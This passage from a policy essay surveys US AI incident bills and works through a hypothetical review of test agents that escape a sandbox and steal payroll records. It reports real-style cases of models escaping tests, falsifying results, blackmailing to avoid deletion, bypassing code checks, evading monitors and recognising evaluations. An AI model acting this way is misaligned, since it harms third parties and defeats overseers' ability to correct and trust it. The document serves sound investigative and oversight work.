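The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The government would license competing organisations to verify companies' safety and could revoke a licence if the work proved inadequate, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach. Fathom supports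 the bill but wants the government to be able to act on gaps in a company's safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

Verifiers could lose their licence for being too lenient, while Illinois' auditors don't seem to face a comparable penalty. But verification is still mainly a periodic check. The bill could also displace state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, it would bring the subject of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws under federal control. In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

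Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. Developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about events such as a model trying to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, even if no one was hurt, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. For the most serious incidents, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders.

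Two other bills would create investigators. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would set up an independent five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, but would not regulate anyone, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. It would focus mainly on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so supporters should make sure the final text clearly covers an attack on a private company like Hugging Face.

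On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says the bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The agency housed the Cyber Safety Review Board until the government dismissed that board's members in 2025. The new board would vote on which incidents to review and could not assign liability. The bill also sets rules on conflicts of interest and access to information.

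Markey's board comes closer than the ROOT CAUSE Act's to what Arnold and Llerena describe, because it would be outside any department. But the ROOT CAUSE Act has sponsors from both parties, which may matter more in this Congress. The act would also establish its board by statute, unlike the board's predecessor. Companies could still distrust the new board, which would be inside CISA, as they did its predecessor.

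Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until new rules exist, and create a federal department to approve systems before deployment. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Objections to a public investigator

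A new board would struggle to find staff. Few people can make sense of thousands of agent transcripts, and AI companies pay them far more than a government would. A board could manage with a small permanent team of experienced accident investigators who hire specialists for each case, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. It would also have to be selective, because the companies are sorting through tens of thousands of incidents and even three thorough investigations a year would be a good result for a board.

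Companies have some reason to worry about their trade secrets, because outside reviewers are attractive targets for hackers. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A board could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records on the company's premises. The need for secrecy is a better reason to control what investigators publish than to limit what they may see, and under a public investigator the company would no longer decide what to redact.

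Public investigations are also slow. The NTSB often takes more than a year, and by then an AI company may have retired the model that failed. METR published its findings within four weeks of its first visit. A public investigator could allow a quick voluntary review while ordering the company to preserve the model, the logs and the messages of the staff on call. It could publish established facts within a month, as ICAO recommends for major air accidents, and take longer to investigate why managers made their decisions.

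The risk of capture grows with time. Investigators who rely on a company's engineers to explain its systems may come to see incidents the way those engineers do, or hope to join them for a much higher salary. Cooling-off periods help, but rotating outside specialists between cases would probably help more, as would publishing the companies' comments on each draft report.

I worry more about political control. A president who wants AI companies to move fast could leave seats on the board empty or appoint people who seldom vote to investigate. Even the NTSB is exposed to political control, since President Trump removed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. A law could require an investigation whenever an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems, so that the board couldn't quietly decline. It could also let the remaining members continue an open case when a seat is vacant.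 Neither rule would protect the board if Congress cut its budget.

The hardest objection to answer is that compulsion might make companies disclose less. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily in July and found attacks that at least two of the victims had not noticed. If every such discovery led to a subpoena, another company's lawyers might advise it not to look. Arnold and Llerena's narrow triggers and Markey's anonymous reports of near misses would help. Congress could also copy the rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Nobody has tested these measures on AI companies, and aviation is an imperfect guide because a plane crash is hard to hide.

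The law would therefore have to make it safer for companies to search for intrusions than not to search. A company that finds an intrusion and reports it promptly could receive a reduced penalty, while a company that deletes its logs or ignores clear warnings could face a much larger penalty. California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to create this incentive for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

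## Staffing a review of a serious AI incident, worked through

Until a public investigator exists, someone at the company has to organise the review of a serious AI incident. Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether its newest model can repair business software. It gives 1,300 agents copies of a payroll program, in a test environment that should have no outside connections. Some of the agents find a working password in the program's settings and get out through a badly configured download service. They log in to the live servers of the firm that sells the program and copy the salary records of 40,000 people.

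The payroll firm notices the intrusion on Thursday, and on Friday morning the developer traces it to its own test. The developer plans to release the next version of the model in seven weeks. Its board asks its newest director, who joined after the board approved the testing programme, to organise a review.

### Friday: keep the records and the model

The director first has the test stopped and all deletion suspended. Her staff then copy:

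- the exact version of the model that took part, its settings and its training records
- every transcript, with the agents' reasoning and the time of each action
- snapshots of the files on the test machines
- network logs from computers that the agents couldn't reach
- alerts, and messages between the staff on duty

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on "model forensics" (the study of why an AI model did something harmful), describes the transcripts and file snapshots as the bare minimum. Even these may not be enough to recreate an incident if the agents used live services on the internet, according to the post. An AI model would then have to imitate those services' replies.

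The practice of recording perishable evidence carries over from aviation. Unlike air crash investigators, AI reviewers can also replay the incident by restarting the agent from the minute before it used the password, as often as they like. They lose this ability if the developer withdraws the model completely, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. The director should therefore have the model isolated, with a copy that reviewers can run on computers with no outside connection.

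Aviation investigations offer less guidance on falsified records, because a failing engine can't alter the flight recorder. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, since AI systems were starting to cover up evidence. This makes the payroll firm's logs valuable, because the developer had no part in making them. Hugging Face, for example, counted about 17,600 automated actions by its attackers in its own analysis, The Decoder reported. The reviewers can pick 100 actions at random from the payroll firm's logs and look for each one in the transcripts.

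Keeping exact times will also save reviewers work. The transcripts METR received from OpenAI had only approximate start and end times, so the reviewers had to estimate when each action happened from clocks the agents had come across. Most estimates were accurate to within minutes, but some may have been off by hours.

### Monday: talk to the people who were there

On Monday the people who built, ran and monitored the test hold an after-action review. A manager from another department spends two hours leading them through the Army's four questions. By the end they should know how the agents got out, which other tests use the same download service, and who will fix it by Wednesday.

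Most of the Army's method applies here, but this meeting comes before a formal investigation, and people's memories change when they hear one another's accounts. Before the meeting, the director therefore asks everyone to write down what they remember, and later gives these notes to the reviewers.

In an Army review, even the opposing force's commander explains his plan, but here the agents are absent from the meeting. Staff can ask the model why it logged in, but they shouldn't treat its answer as testimony. When Anthropic stopped Claude Mythos 5 at points in its recorded attack and asked whether its actions might do real harm, its answers acknowledged the possibility 13 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and the answers also changed with the wording of the questions.

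### Tuesday: decide whether outsiders must lead

Outsiders can't lead every review when companies are sorting through tens of thousands of incidents. The developer should have written a rule before it needed one. A workable version would have three levels:

- **Insiders review it alone** if the agents broke a rule but stayed inside the test environment and left the records intact.
- **Insiders lead and an outsider checks their work** if the agents reached the internet but didn't enter anyone's systems.
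- **Outsiders lead** if the agents entered another organisation's systems, tampered with records or hid what they were doing from people, or if staff had ignored a warning.

The payroll incident belongs at the third level as soon as the developer confirms the break-in. A rule based only on damage would have missed OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

This step is based on the Army's practice of passing a case to a higher commander, and on the US law that puts outsiders on the board after a serious aircraft crash. A crash is obvious at once, but nobody may know how serious an AI incident is until someone has read the transcripts. When in doubt, the director should choose the higher level, because she can reduce the review later but can't easily undo a week of insiders' work on the evidence.

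### Choosing the commissioner and the payer

The director didn't approve the tests, so she could commission the review herself, but she has to work with the directors who did. The payroll firm isn't neutral either, because its staff left a working password in the program. The two companies could each appoint one member of a panel and agree on a third to chair it, perhaps a retired judge or accident investigator. The panel would choose the reviewers and receive their report.

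The developer pays the whole fee in advance to a university, which sets aside a tenth to pay a second team to repeat part of the work. This arrangement, based on the Gujarat audits, would probably help less in AI, because evaluators also depend on the developer for access to its next model. Before the review begins, the developer could sign agreements giving any evaluator on the team access to its next two models, and promise to honour them whatever the findings. This is untested, but if the developer refuses, the evaluators will at least know that their future access is at risk.

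Law firms and forensic companies can start fastest, and their methods for tracing a hacker also work well on an AI agent. They can establish which password the agents used and what the agents copied. They are less likely to know how to determine why an agent used the password.

### What the team has to find out

METR published a framework for this kind of investigation on 28 July, which The Decoder summarised. One group of questions concerns behaviour:

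- Which models took part, in what conditions, and with which safeguards on?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they try to deceive people, or work together?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

The remaining questions are about the root cause: whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

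METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or test environments, interview staff, and use AI to search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigation would also involve retraining a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts.

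The framework focuses on the models, so the panel adds questions about people: who approved the test, who checked the network connection, and whether anyone saw an alert on Tuesday.

The hardest question is whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action a "mistake" if the AI system didn't realise it would cause harm, and "misalignment" if the system knew the action went against the user's intent and took it anyway. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues explain in *Why Did My Model Do That?* that a confused model and a scheming one need very different fixes. If the agents thought the payroll firm's servers were part of the test, clearer instructions might be enough. If they knew the servers weren't part of it, they may look for a way around the instructions.

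The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 per cent of runs when they threatened to delete it. The figure fell to 18 per cent after researchers removed an instruction to think about its situation and what this meant for its goals. But these cases were chosen to make a point, so they can't show how often the innocent explanation is right. Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed in the opposite direction, from operational failure in July to recklessness in September. The company that built the model will usually prefer the innocent explanation, which is a good reason to have someone else run the experiments.

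In one such experiment from the post, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to make a small change to some software, but a check blocked the change because of old errors elsewhere in the code. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never advised anyone else to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

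The researchers then let Kimi choose how thoroughly someone would review its work, and it didn't pick the weaker review more often after cheating. They concluded that Kimi was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned in the sense of knowing the developer would disapprove. They also warned that Kimi might have recognised the test.

The payroll team can restart its agents 200 times from just before the login, then do the same with an added line identifying the server as a real company's. If the logins nearly stop, the agents probably didn't realise this the first time. Anthropic got a similar result with Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

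The team should also test how long any improvement lasts. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped only 40 per cent of the time. A developer that tested only the immediate reminder would think it had fixed the problem.

Sometimes the evidence won't fit either category. Mythos 5 seems to have used biased reasoning to conclude that a real network was simulated, which is neither an honest mistake nor clearly a knowing violation. The cause in training can be even harder to find. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of this reasoning and couldn't identify a single root cause. The payroll reviewers should therefore be free to report that they don't know how to classify the behavior or what caused it.

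### The people on the team

These questions call for someone who can trace an intrusion, someone who can run experiments on a model, people to read transcripts, a specialist in training, and an investigator who knows how to interview nervous staff. Applying the earlier rule on insiders gives this team:

| Role | Where to find them | Permitted prior involvement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead investigator | A transport or nuclear safety agency | None | Member |
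| Interviewer | Hospital or industrial safety | None | Member |
| Intrusion specialist | A security firm with no contracts with either company | None | Member |
| Model forensics lead | A university | Research on the developer's public models | Member |
| Six transcript readers | Evaluation nonprofits | Tests of the developer's other models, but not of this one or its monitoring | Advisers |
| Training specialist | A competitor, or someone who recently left one | None in this model, with any shares disclosed | Adviser |
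| Records engineer | The developer | Work on unrelated systems | Adviser |
| Payroll engineer | The payroll firm | Work on other products | Adviser |
| Test designers, on-call staff and approving managers | The developer | Any | Witnesses |
| Whoever left the password in the program | The payroll firm | Any | Witness |

Most experts on frontier AI have ties to the industry, but only three of these roles need such an expert. The lead investigator and the interviewer can learn in a morning what a transcript is, so the panel has no good reason to compromise on their independence. It can draw its specialists from several organisations. Brundage and colleagues recommend such consortia where no single auditor has all the expertise.

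The two companies' engineers work under the lead investigator and check each other, like the parties to an NTSB investigation. But nobody on the team will defend the agents the way a pilots' union defends a crew, so the model forensics lead has to make sure the team takes innocent explanations for the agents' actions seriously.

### How many people, and for how long

This example uses 1,300 transcripts, the same number as in the Hugging Face review. At 30 minutes each, one person would need 650 hours, or about 81 eight-hour days, to read them. The three Hugging Face reviewers had six days on site, or 18 person-days (144 hours). Even if they had done nothing but read, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript.

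Thirty minutes is still only enough time to skim a transcript. Many of those transcripts ran to several million tokens. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, one million tokens is about 750,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that and would cover 1 per cent of it in half an hour. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length in full would take one person working full time about 37 years.

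More staff would solve only part of the problem. Six readers could skim everything in just under three weeks, but they would need six years to read it all properly.

Random sampling works well for finding common behaviour. Skimming a sample of 100 transcripts takes 50 hours. At least 96 transcripts in the Hugging Face records contained falsified results, and a sample of that size would include about seven of them. The chance of drawing none is below one in a thousand, although a reader could still miss the falsification.

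But a sample of 100 has only about a one in 13 chance of including any particular agent, such as the one that organised the others. Readers can improve their chances by tracing instructions back to whoever gave them. When METR did this for 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that began with the same coordinator.

AI analysis is the only way to cover everything, but people still have to read the results. METR ran 12 AI searches across the full set of Hugging Face transcripts and didn't have time to read or use much of the output from three, including one on how agents evaded security checks. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. He also said the AI agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the ones under investigation.

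### Checking the AI analyst

An AI analyst can be careless, credulous or biased towards the agents it is reading about. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, include mislabelling among four failures they saw in leading models working as agents. The payroll team can check for this in four steps:

1. Two models from different makers, neither of them the developer, label every transcript separately. At least one should be an openly available model that runs on the developer's premises, so that no confidential records leave the building.
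2. Each model first sees only the agents' commands and the computers' replies, and then the agents' reasoning as well. If a label becomes milder after the model has read the reasoning, a person checks it.
3. The team hides 20 transcripts with known answers among the rest. If a model misses several of them, the team rewrites its instructions and starts again.
4. People re-read every transcript on which the models disagree, plus a random sample of those that both cleared, without seeing either model's labels.

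The second step guards against the kind of persuasive reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitor.

The size of the sample in the fourth step matters a great deal. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the sample size. Suppose the two models disagree about whether an agent hid something in 150 transcripts, and both clear another 1,000. If people re-read 60 of the cleared transcripts at random and find nothing, up to 5 per cent of the 1,000, or 50 transcripts, could still be missed cases. If they re-read 300 and find nothing, that falls to 1 per cent, or about ten.

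At half an hour each, re-reading 300 cleared transcripts and the 150 disputed ones takes 225 hours. That is just under a week for six readers, about a third of the time they would need to skim everything. The estimate still depends on people noticing what they read. Two models can also miss the same things, so their agreement alone is weak evidence.

The other tasks probably need more time than the reading. A rough plan might allow 30 person-days for reading, 30 for reconstructing the intrusion, 40 for experiments on the model, 50 for interviews and 40 for writing. These guesses add up to 190 person-days, more than ten times what the Hugging Face reviewers had on site.

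### The terms, and a release in week seven

Most of the terms can follow the clauses for the ambulance service. The AI review also needs the right to run the model and search its training data. The developer may worry about showing its training methods to a competitor's former employee. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

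The panel asks for the basic facts in 30 days and a full report in 12 weeks. The developer plans to release its next model in week seven, so the full report could describe a model that customers have already stopped using. After a plane crash, a regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type until someone finds the fault. These reviewers can't stop a release, and the panel can only do so if the developer agrees.

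The terms can at least require that the reviewers get the new version two weeks before its release. The reviewers repeat the 200 restarts with it, and the developer publishes the result on release day. If the new agents still use the password, the board has to write down why it is releasing the model anyway.

A good result would be only weak reassurance, because the new agents might recognise the test as a simulation, as Anthropic's newer models did. The reviewers should state which version they tested and under what conditions, and withdraw any finding that no longer applies after an update. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for audits of AI companies.

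### Publishing

The payroll firm should learn what the agents copied as soon as the developer knows, and the 40,000 people affected shouldn't have to wait for the 30-day report. That report covers what happened, which model did it and whether the vulnerability is fixed. The full report adds why the agents logged in, as far as the team could establish, and which staff decisions allowed them to.

The panel, both boards and any interested regulator get the complete report. The public version leaves out working passwords, personal data and unfixed flaws, and marks each cut.

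The developer should also publish some of the transcripts. The NTSB puts much of its evidence in a public docket, and Anthropic did something similar when it released the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack for others to study. A researcher who doubts that the payroll agents made an honest mistake could then read what they did after finding the password.
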